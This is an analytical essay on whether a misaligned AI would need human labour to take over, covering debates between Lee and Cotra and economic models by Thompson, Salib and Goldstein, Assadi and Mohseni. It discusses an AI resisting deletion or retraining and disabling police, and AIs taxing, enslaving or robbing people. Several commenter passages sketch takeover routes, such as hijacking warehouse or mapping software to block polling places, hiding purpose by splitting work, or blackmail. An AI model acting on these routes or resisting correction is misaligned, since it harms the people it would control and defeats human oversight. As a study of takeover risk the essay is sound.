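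If an AI builds a large factory in a developed country, the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. It will also need a large skilled workforce, and some of the workers will guess that they are making killer robots and tell the government. If it goes to a deserted Pacific island, it has to build ports and airports before it can start on the factory, and the US government will probably notice the deliveries. It could pay people to run small secret workshops worldwide, but these would produce small arms, and a global war also takes heavy equipment. Lee admitted that a superintelligent AI might think of something he couldn't, but he still expected governments to notice and stop any non-state actor that tried to build a first-rate military.

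One commenter in the same discussion pointed out that he could earn money from remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit, and thought an AI could do the same. A rule against AI systems spending money would come under heavy economic pressure, and an AI could break into somebody's email and blackmail them instead. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI can't act in the physical world at all, but it doesn't refute Lee's argument. Lee grants the AI a trillion dollars to spend on workers, and argues that those workers would be able to see what was going on.

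An AI that needs human workers might hide its purpose from them by splitting up the work so that nobody sees the whole project. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were making a bomb, though they knew they were working for the US government, which could take the land it wanted and keep outsiders away. A private builder with a similar project would have to explain itself to a government.

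Another commenter suggested that an AI wouldn't need conspirators if it took over systems that people already obey. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pick and pack items by following the software's instructions, so a rogue AI in control of it could ship anything anywhere without their knowing. It could then use faked phone calls to persuade gullible customers to assemble small drones. An AI inside Google Maps could send drivers wherever it liked, to block roads or keep people away from polling places. Someone replied that it was hard to see how traffic jams and consumer drones would lead to control of the world. The first commenter answered that it depends on what "taking over" means, because an AI that wanted influence might only need to keep certain people from voting or getting to meetings.

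The warehouse example weakens Lee's argument, because it shows that people can do physical work for an AI without seeing anything to report. But it's much less convincing as a way for an AI to build an army. Warehouse software can ship only goods that somebody already makes, and Amazon would soon have to account for missing stock and confused customers.

A bigger difficulty, which neither commenter raised, is that Lee's argument assumes robot factories are unusual. If robots become useful, companies will build dozens of very large factories for them, AI systems will help design and manage many of these, and permits will be routine. Inspectors would expect to see robots there, so the robots wouldn't raise suspicion. Governments will also order military robots openly, and an AI that runs the production line for such an order will have a government's backing. Lee gives good reasons to think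 that a rogue AI couldn't secretly arm itself in today's economy, but those reasons would weaken as robots became common.

### Damage, command of labour and self-sufficiency

Much of the confusion about whether AI "needs" people comes from treating three abilities as one.

- **Damage.** The AI could kill a great many people or wreck the systems they live by.
- **Command of labour.** It could pay, trick or force enough people to keep its machines running.
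- **Self-sufficiency.** It could run its machines and build more of them without people.

An AI would need the least help from people to cause damage. If it released a pathogen or shut down a power grid, it would need working computers only until the attack was over. But it would lose those computers soon afterwards if the attack killed the people who maintained them. AI Impacts used this point against Yudkowsky's scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone on Earth in the same second. If an AI did that in a society like today's, the power stations would stop for lack of staff and spare parts, and nobody would make new chips, so the AI would have destroyed itself too.

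The post also considers whether the AI might be clever enough to rebuild the whole supply chain by itself. It might, but its future would depend on skills it had never tried, and people would notice if it tried them. An AI running a chip factory is much easier to spot than an AI lying about its goals. One reader complained that the post had missed obvious partial solutions because it never seriously tried to plan from the AI's side. Relying on people to notice also has a simpler problem. Chip makers and power companies would like to automate their own plants, so they would run most of the tests themselves, in public, and be pleased when the AI passed.

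The suicide argument also gives no protection against an AI that doesn't care about surviving or misjudges what it can do. And it applies only to killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between severe disruption, human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and says that evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for another. In its account, people could permanently lose influence over civilisation's course without any disaster, while remaining alive and even prosperous.

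An AI could take over in that sense just by commanding human labour. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work for them. Human rulers, including La Boétie's tyrant, have always depended on other people's work in this way. Like them, an AI would only need to prevent people from refusing to work in numbers large enough to threaten its control.

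How much of the human economy an AI would have to keep running depends on how many workers it needs. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems would need tens of millions of people to keep them going. Those people would have families and need farms and hospitals, so an AI that depended on them would have to preserve much of the economy. A few thousand workers, by contrast, could live at guarded sites. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important to takeover scenarios. Lee doubts that the number will fall that far while AI still needs people at all, because the remaining jobs are scattered across mines, forests and crawl spaces around the world.

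Workers' bargaining power also depends on their skill. Cotra and Lee both imagine people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical task an AI describes. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. A TSMC engineer who refuses to work takes years of experience with her, but someone who only follows physical instructions is as easy to replace as a supporter drawn from a huge selectorate. So an AI could still need millions of people without needing any particular one, which would make it much harder for a small group to win anything by refusing.

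As long as AI systems depend on human labor, enough people refusing to work would eventually stop the machines too, though everyone might suffer badly in the meantime. A self-sufficient AI would keep running even if everyone stopped work, so people could no longer threaten it by refusing. That would also change the terms it had reason to offer them.

### How soon the chain could run itself

Cotra defines the milestone as the point at which AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she wrote that AI systems might reach it within five years and more likely than not would within ten. A forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2026 at 2.5%.

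Her forecast assumes that companies automate research and physical production at the same time, and that AI systems become much more intelligent overall. She also expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay the AI industry by at most a couple of years once the abilities exist, because it is lightly regulated and keen to automate itself. If a supplier were slow to change, an AI company could do that supplier's work itself.

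A later post in Planned Obsolescence breaks the path into stages. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when machines can produce anything there without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up, as it would in chess. Cotra thinks AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, leaving mainly the task of building and deploying enough robots. Her optimism about robots therefore depends mostly on her expectations about AI research, and her physical forecast would slip if that research proved hard to automate.

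Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He has reported on robots for years and seen them spread slowly even when they worked. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, which delivers lunches with small wheeled robots, and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not widespread. A humanoid is far harder to build than a box on wheels. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades and heals when it's cut. Lee estimates that even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a person, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable copies.

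Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited mainly by their software, while Lee puts more weight on their hardware. Binder (2026) supports Cotra in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-fingered hook, so crude hands can do skilled work when they are controlled well enough. Binder adds that if a $30,000 robot can replace a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working round the clock.

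These are good arguments about dexterity, but they don't address Lee's worry about durability. The number of robots in service eventually levels off at yearly production multiplied by working life. If factories make 5 million robots a year and each lasts ten years, the fleet levels off at 50 million, roughly enough to replace the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess. With a working life of one year, the fleet would be only 5 million, and many of those robots would be busy repairing the others.

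Denain and Rivière suggest how soon production could reach that level. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that human managers run the expansion, and they don't account for robots building robots, so an AI-run industry might grow faster. They also assume the surge in demand, which will happen only if somebody first makes humanoids useful.

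Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow once it existed. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry holds. He then applies a method devised by John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, supplying each other with what they need, including robots. Binder finds that output could double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Starting from today's equipment, electricity generation would take about four years to double. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow the rest of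 the economy.

Binder starts counting from the point when AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and he doesn't try to say when that will be. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought describe three phases. AI systems first direct human labour, then robots build more robots unaided, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss even faster growth than Binder does. They consider a case for an economy that doubles every week, as well as the limits that natural resources would set. People are still essential in the first phase, even though AI systems already direct the work.

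Binder answers the objection that some tasks may be hard to automate by pointing out that people freed from other tasks could do them. If machines could do 19 tasks in 20, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This is a reasonable argument about growth, but it doesn't show that AI would stop depending on people. If people still did one essential task in 20, they could halt the whole economy by refusing to do it, even after it had grown twentyfold. Lee's claim that AI will need people for decades is therefore compatible with nearly all of Binder's growth figures.

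Nobody has counted how many people the chain needs now. Cotra would like researchers to map the chain and track the number as it shrinks. She also expects a confusing period when robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the few people left in the chain are irreplaceable. People might then give up leverage they still have or rely on leverage they have already lost.

A society could also decide to keep machines dependent on it. One commenter on Lee's 2023 essay proposed banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers and power lines. Another thought it would be enough to require on-site operators, each controlling up to ten repair robots. The first objected that inspectors can see how dexterous a robot is but can't easily tell whether someone has connected it to the internet. Binder doubts that any such ban would last, because the countries that allowed the robots would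 become vastly richer within a few years. A rogue AI trying to become self-sufficient would need only one of those countries to let it build.

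## Why a stronger AI might trade or tax rather than take everything

An AI that can't run its own supply chain needs people to work for it, but it doesn't have to treat them well. It might pay them, take a share of what they make, or seize everything they have. Several writers argue that even an AI much stronger than people would often not seize everything, because it would end up with less than if it traded with people or taxed them. None of their arguments requires the AI to care about people. The arguments differ in what people must be useful for, and therefore in how long the protection would last as machines took over more jobs.

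### Trading with someone worse at everything

The simplest reason to trade is comparative advantage, which economists use to explain trade between countries with very different productivity. Someone who is worse at every job can still be worth hiring, because each side, when it does one job, gives up whatever else it could have done with the time.

Suppose an AI has ten hours of computing time and needs 50 repairs to its servers. In an hour it can either produce 20 designs, which both it and people value, or direct robots through 10 repairs. A person can produce 1 design or 5 repairs in an hour, so the AI is better at both. Working alone, the AI spends five hours on repairs and five making 100 designs. If it instead hires ten people for an hour each and pays them one design per repair, it can spend all ten hours on designs. It produces 200, pays out 50 and keeps 150. The ten people get 50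 designs instead of the 10 they could have made themselves in that time.

The AI gains from trade because it gives up two designs for each repair it does, whereas a person gives up only a fifth of a design. Both sides are better off if they exchange a repair for any amount between those two, and bargaining determines the amount.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein imagine a misaligned AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Even if it were better than people at maintaining its hardware, it might still pay them to do it, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine, because doing the work itself would take it away from finding primes. Since there are infinitely many primes, it would always have more to find, so becoming more intelligent wouldn't by itself end the trade.

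However, an AI can copy itself, so it probably won't be short of time. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be short of something else, such as chips or electricity, and they concede that the outcome depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people and saving its chips for other work. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

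In the same example, suppose the land and energy that support the ten workers could instead run the AI for another three hours. It would then have thirteen hours, spend five on repairs and produce 160 designs, 10 more than it gets by trading, so it would prefer to take the resources. If they would run it for only two more hours, it would produce 140 designs and prefer to trade. These figures leave out what the AI would lose in a fight over the resources, which makes trade more attractive.

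A shortage of chips probably wouldn't protect people for long. Chip factories need power, water and land, so an AI that could build more factories would compete with people for those resources. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on, and the argument only holds if the AI has to pay them at all.

### When punishment or flight protects people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), University of Mississippi economist Henry Thompson drops the assumption that the AI has to pay. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that people own. He first assumes that people can punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step.

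At first, a government is strong enough to impose sanctions. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can accept the loss, or they can recover the zinc and punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy than be punished. Its choice therefore depends on whether it believes people would punish it, which they will do only if punishing it harms them less than the theft does. If a theft does people 10 units of harm and punishing the AI would do them 3, the AI expects punishment and buys. If punishing it would do them 30, the AI steals and people accept the loss.

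Thompson concludes that people might reasonably tolerate some theft by an AI, as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. But punishing an AI would become more disruptive as hospitals and companies came to rely on it, so a credible threat of punishment could be empty ten years later. An AI could also steal in amounts too small to be worth punishing individually. A government that expected a long series of thefts would have good reason to punish the first one even at a loss, but Thompson considers only a single encounter and leaves this out.

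Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People can now move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, and if the local AI takes everything, they leave for good. It may therefore do better by "skimming", taking part of their output every year but leaving them enough that they stay. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs attract people by robbing them less. The AI no longer pays for anything, because it can always get more by taking.

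This protection would be uneven, because engineers can move abroad more easily than farmers and zinc deposits can't be moved at all. It also requires rivals that take people in instead of sending them back. Whether rival AIs would compete in this way is a separate question.

### A ruler who taxes

In Thompson's third case, one AI dominates everywhere and people have nowhere to go. He applies an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes all he can carry from a village, because he won't be back. A "stationary bandit", who settles there and keeps other bandits out, does better by taking a regular share, since villagers who expect to lose the whole harvest won't plant one. Olson called this stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest".

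Thompson's version needs four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the year it takes everything.
- *T* is what it gets each year if it taxes people and leaves them enough to keep producing.
- *s* is what it gets in each year after it has taken everything, when people have little reason to produce.
- *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the AI's patience. If *δ* is 0.9, a tonne of zinc next year is worth as much to it as nine-tenths of a tonne today.

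Taxing for ever is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). Stealing is worth *S* in the first year and *s* in every later year, which adds up to *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore taxes if

*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *δ*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δS* + *δs*, and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

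The right side is the extra zinc the AI gets this year by taking everything. The left side is larger if the AI is more patient or if its income falls further after the theft. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals takes a share or takes everything, where *s* is what it gets after people have fled.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. The AI taxes if 95*δ* is at least 70, which requires a *δ* of at least about 0.74. If *δ* is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 to the AI and stealing is worth 145, so it taxes. If *δ* is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 105, so it steals.

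Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough to trade or tax rather than plunder, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself, so most of its existence lies in the future. He also warns against a proposal to make AI systems less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown by making them care only about the short term, because such a system would be more likely to plunder if it became powerful anyway.

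The warning is sensible, but an AI that could last a long time wouldn't necessarily be patient. An AI that cared equally about every year but saw a one in three chance of losing control each year would act as if *δ* were 0.67, and would steal. A rogue AI that expected its developer's next model to displace it within months would be in much the same position as a dying dictator.

A bigger problem is the value of *s*. Taxing pays only because the mine produces so little after a theft, and the mine produces little only if it needs willing miners. As the AI gets better at running the mine with robots, *s* rises and taxing requires more patience:

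| What the AI gets each year after taking everything (*s*) | Patience it needs to prefer taxing (*δ*) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | No amount is enough |

If *s* is at least as large as *T*, taking everything gives the AI 100 instead of 30 in the first year and at least 30 in every year after that, so taxing never makes up the difference, however much the AI cares about the future. In the condition, *S* − *s* is then no larger than *S* − *T*, and multiplying it by a number below 1 makes it smaller.

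A patient AI could even be worse for people, because it would be willing to spend its tax revenue on robots for years if they would eventually produce more than the tax did. It would tax people until the robots were ready and then take the mine. This can't happen in Thompson's model, where *T* and *s* never change.

Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI and thinks it would have little reason to steal. If its work harmed people as a side effect, for instance through pollution, they might be able to pay it to stop. This is plausible only for an AI with no use for anything people own, and an AI that doesn't need human workers may still want human property, such as mines.

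Even when the condition holds, the tax may leave people very badly off. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but argues that a patient slave-owner would give them food, healthcare and education if this raised their output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. By the same reasoning, the AI would have no motive to feed people too old or ill to work. Thompson suggests that the AI might also bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, as human rulers have sometimes done to encourage investment, but nobody could hold it to that promise if it had no rivals.

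An AI that taxes everybody and sets the rate has already taken over. Olson's argument gives a reason why an AI might leave people alive and working after a takeover, but no reason to think a takeover is less likely.

### Payment before the goods exist

A taxing AI spares people because it expects to collect again. In Thompson's last case, the AI lacks this motive because it has only one chance to take from people. This might happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc. Thompson adapts Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa, where people faced a similar danger.

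This time people move first. If they mine a large surplus, the AI steals it, but if they mine only enough for their own needs, there is hardly anything to steal. To get more, the AI has to pay in advance for zinc they will mine later. People do better to deliver that zinc, because the AI would seize the little they had if they took the payment and delivered nothing.

The AI pays if the zinc, discounted for the delay before delivery, is worth at least as much to it as what it could get by ignoring people and doing something else. If the zinc is worth 20 on delivery and the alternative is worth 10 now, the AI pays as long as it values a gain on delivery at least half as much as the same gain now. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they stay poor but are not robbed.

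A stronger AI might trade with people because it can't steal goods they haven't produced yet. But slave-owners forced people to produce goods, and an AI this strong could presumably do the same. The payment also has to be something the AI can't take back when it collects the goods. Medical knowledge or food would work, but gold would not.

Thompson's cases also rank the AI's options differently. In the taxing case, he assumes the AI gets more by robbing discouraged people every year than by trading with them. Here he assumes it gets more by trading than by robbing people who live at subsistence. Both can be true only if people here cut production much further than in the taxing case. Most people in a modern economy grow no food, so they could hardly live that way for long.

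Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is impatient. This is reassuring only while *s* stays below *T*.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein consider a weaker AI than Thompson does, one that might win or lose an open conflict with people. They argue that current law pushes both sides to strike first. A company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at any time. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't achieve its goals if it is deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to resist. The police and government would side with the owner, so the AI also has a reason to disable them permanently, so that they can't regroup.

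They illustrate this with invented payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If it holds back, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Both sides therefore attack whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on a large advantage for whoever strikes first, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game.

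Threatening the AI with penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects deletion. A law against deleting it might help, but only for some payoffs. The AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to rebellion, and people would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. A total of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions, but 3,999 is not. People would also lose whatever the AI gained, so the AI would have good reason to doubt that they would keep the law in force.

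Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. A court could enforce an agreement to swap some computing time for a new vaccine, but it couldn't enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner could destroy the courts. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue would stop people from using threats of damage to impose their terms.

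In the example, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned just over 5,000, more than it could have won with a surprise attack, and the benefits keep growing as long as the trade continues.

Salib and Goldstein leave patience out of this calculation. If later trades count for less, their total value may never reach 5,000, however many there are. They say in a note that including patience would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this holds only if each trade counts for at least 99.94% as much as the one before. That requires an annual *δ* of about 0.80 with a trade every day, which is not especially demanding, and about 0.97 with a trade every week. Their argument therefore needs a great deal of trade, and they do expect billions of contracts.

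War also remains a stable outcome after AI systems get these rights. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by striking and nothing by waiting for the next delivery. Trade makes peace the best outcome for both sides, but each has to believe that the other will choose it. Weingast's two groups of citizens faced the same difficulty.

Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities as evidence that trade reduces violence. Cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims tend to have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it more plausible that trade reduces violence in general, but the main worry about AI is that it could copy itself and so do without human labour, and the people in these studies could not replace each other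 that way.

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would restrain some AIs, but they exclude systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They also accept that the argument fails if people have nothing left to offer. An AI might buy land or minerals from people who could do no useful work, but these sales would protect them only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

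The protection could end earlier than that. Repeated trade keeps the peace only if neither side knows when the trading will end. An AI that could predict when robots would replace its human suppliers could work out how many trades were left. With fewer than 1,667 to go, it would gain more by attacking. People could make the same calculation, which would give them a reason to attack first.

### Robbery as a precedent

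Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, also wants AI systems to own property, but his argument in *The case for AI property rights* would still apply if people did no useful work. He imagines people living on income from land and shares while AIs do the work. The AIs would own property too, and would want other AIs to keep working and investing. If they took people's property, each AI would have to wonder whether its own would be taken next.

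Guive Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaskans' property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to make this legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. His historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of seizing industry and crops in Russia between 1918 and 1921. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

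Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so property policy can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly everyone's property, whereas AIs might rob only humans. Rulers have sometimes robbed one group while reassuring everyone else. Salib and Goldstein note that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his debts to them came due, and this didn't destroy the property rights of English landowners. Assadi discusses the removal of the Cherokees, whose treaties with the United States didn't save their land. He argues that the removal hurt the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers and the wars with them got worse. But it didn't stop other Americans from investing.

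Assadi also cites Hanson's 2009 post "Prefer Law to Values". Hanson argues there that people should worry less about whether AIs share their values and more about whether AIs and people live under the same law. This is appealing because people already deal safely with strangers and companies whose goals they don't share, and nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the right goals. But a law protects people from a stronger party only if somebody can enforce it or the stronger party needs it. Assadi uses the argument from precedent to try to show that AIs would need it.

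He accepts that a single AI able to kill everyone and rebuild the economy alone would have no such need. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software, which might produce such an AI, at 5–10%.

A company might also refuse to build an AI that it didn't own. Assadi replies that companies would have to train AIs with the goal of repaying their creators, which would give the companies a commercial reason to get the AIs' goals right. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, points out that a company able to do this could probably make its AI do whatever the company wanted, so people wouldn't need the protection of property rights. Assadi answers that even if the first AIs are easy to align, the goals of later generations may drift, and people would need the protection then. He also suggests that a company could keep a share of its AI's earnings.

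### Rules that leave people out

Even if AIs need property rights, they could write rules that protect only themselves. Filan suggests that they might protect only those who still do useful work. People would then lose everything, and AIs that do such work would have no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi replies that most working AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete. An AI that had saved for that day wouldn't want a rule that let others rob anyone who was no longer useful. Filan then supposes that the best AIs do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs doing the other 40% would still see the danger, and might strike or demand higher pay. When Filan suggests that the best AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves, Assadi says the weaker ones might destroy the machines first. He adds that an economy may always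 need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the best AIs would end up having to build more of them.

These are fairly good answers to a rule that protects the useful. They are weaker against a rule that protects every AI, including retired ones, but no people, because an obsolete AI would have nothing to fear from it.

Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world in this way. Most possible divisions between groups never lead to war, and he expects people and many different kinds of AI to work together in mixed organisations. He thinks people would be more likely to create the division by denying AIs any rights, and points to slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. His view is reasonable if AIs enter the economy gradually. But AIs that wanted to rob people together would need a limit on whom they robbed, much as Weingast's citizens need a clear constitutional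 rule, and all of them could easily recognise the rule "rob people but never AIs".

Filan also argues that the gap between AIs and people may be more like the gap between people and animals, whose property nobody respects. Assadi borrows Grace's reply that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. People can understand offers, even if they can't follow everything an AI does. An ice cream seller on a beach may not understand how Amazon's corporate structure works, but Amazon still doesn't rob him. Filan objects that pigs seem to understand that they don't want to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answers that pigs can't reciprocate, and that AIs will know stronger AIs are coming, whereas most people have never had to think about how their successors might treat them.

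The ice-cream seller can also call the police, and Amazon doesn't run the police or the courts. AIs might come to run both, and then people would have to rely entirely on the AIs' fear of setting a bad precedent.

That fear might prevent outright robbery but still allow slower losses. Governments regularly tax land and wealth without making owners give up on property altogether. AIs that controlled the law could set a tax on human-owned property that took all its earnings plus 5% of its value each year. People would lose half of what they owned in about fourteen years, without any AI having to break the rules that protected its own property.

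## What bargaining leaves to the weaker side

People might even agree to losses like these if refusing would leave them even worse off. Suppose a village catches 60 tonnes of fish a year from a lake, and then a company arrives with trawlers. If the two can't agree on who fishes where, they get in each other's way, and the village catches 30 tonnes and the company 50. If they cooperate, they catch 100 tonnes between them. A deal that gives the village 40 tonnes and the company 60 makes each side 10 tonnes better off than without a deal. Nobody has used force, but the village has a third less fish than before the company came.

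The 30 tonnes are the village's disagreement point, which is what it would have left if bargaining failed. The 60 tonnes correspond to people's pre-AI baseline, which is how well off they were before advanced AI existed. In the theory of bargaining that John Nash published in 1950, two sides share the gains from cooperating, and each measures its gains from its disagreement point, not from what it had before they met.

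In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) applies this theory to people and AI. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both species. Mohseni challenges the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for people whatever the AI cares about. The relationship counts as good for people if they end up better off than they were before AI. This is a stricter test than avoiding a takeover, because people could become poorer and still govern themselves.

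### The share people need

In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only if it gets more back. Suppose it can produce 100 units of whatever it wants with people's help and 70 without. It will give up as many as 30 units to keep their help, because beyond that it does better alone.

How much people need depends on what they can do with their resources. If AI makes people's resources five times as productive, they can live as well as before on a fifth of them. They then need 20 units, and the AI will hand over up to 30, so both can gain. If the AI could produce 90 units alone, it would hand over at most 10, and any deal it accepted would leave people worse off than before.

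Mohseni writes θ (theta) for the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. People get a share *x* of the resources, and *x*<sub>h</sub> is the share that restores their baseline, here 1/5 or 0.2. Exchange can leave both sides better off only if

*x*<sub>h</sub> < 1 − θ

With an *x*<sub>h</sub> of 0.2, θ must be below 0.8. The AI must also give people enough to sustain their work and the institutions it relies on. The example assumes this takes at most 0.2 of the resources. If it took 0.3, exchange would stop working at a θ of 0.7.

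The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. An AI that produces 1,000 units with people and 700 without them will still give up to 30% of its resources in exchange for their help. Becoming far more capable than people therefore doesn't end the exchange unless the AI also becomes more independent of them.

People have a second source of leverage if they can do damage. Mohseni writes γ (gamma) for the fraction of the AI's full output that it would lose in a conflict with them. The two sources add up, so the condition becomes

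*x*<sub>h</sub> < 1 − θ + γ

At a θ of 0.9, people's work gives them leverage of 0.1, and they must also be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output. At full independence, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth. By then the relationship is no longer a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people didn't exist and gives them something only to avoid the damage.

Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI improves. If people can destroy 30 units of output, they can destroy 30% of it when the total is 100 but only 3% when the total is 1,000. This applies to damage of a fixed size, such as what a given stock of missiles could do, but an off-switch or control of the electricity supply could deprive the AI of the same fraction of its output however much it produced. People would have to be willing to use these, though, and they would become less willing as they relied more on what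 the AI made.

The condition also limits two reassurances that economists offer. Comparative advantage shows that human work adds something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1, but people need that work to add more than *x*<sub>h</sub>. Mohseni finds that if several AIs bid for human workers, competition can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ. If θ is 0.9, people would get at most 10 of the 20 units they need, however many AIs bid.

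Thompson's model of a taxing AI is more hopeful than Mohseni's mainly because Thompson keeps fixed what the AI can get without willing workers, and in the hopeful cases this is low enough that the AI does better by taxing people. Mohseni assumes that it rises until the AI needs nothing from people. Neither derives the assumption, and it is essentially what Cotra and Lee disagree about when they argue over robots and chip factories. Mohseni accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on them need not end. Thompson and Mohseni also ask different questions, since a population that a patient AI taxes heavily has escaped Thompson's worst case but may be much worse off than it was before AI.

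### Who gets the gains

Even when a deal could benefit both sides, they may settle on a different one. In the model, bargaining power covers advantages, such as patience and speed, that affect how the two sides split their gains. An AI with all the bargaining power gives people only what they would get without a deal (their disagreement point), or whatever it takes to keep them working, if that is more.

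Suppose a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half their pre-AI welfare, because they would lose a conflict or because the AI would outbid them for land and energy. Mohseni assumes that each extra unit of resources matters less to people than the one before. Given this and the fivefold rise in productivity, an AI with all the bargaining power could keep them at half their former welfare by giving them about 7.6% of the resources, provided this was enough to keep them working. It could do so even at a θ of 0, when it could produce nothing without them.

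Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but an AI with no concern for people agreed to one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities. When independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all low, which is roughly the situation early on, exchange worked in 99.6% of cases.

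People also get a worse deal if the AI can choose among them. Suppose two identical mining regions can each supply a mineral that the AI needs. If one asks for more than it would have without a deal, the other can undercut it, and this continues until neither gains anything by selling. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the mineral. The regions can avoid it by selling jointly, as a cartel. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, an input that the AI can't get from anyone else. TSMC's engineers have some leverage, while workers who follow instructions through an earpiece have almost none unless they organise.

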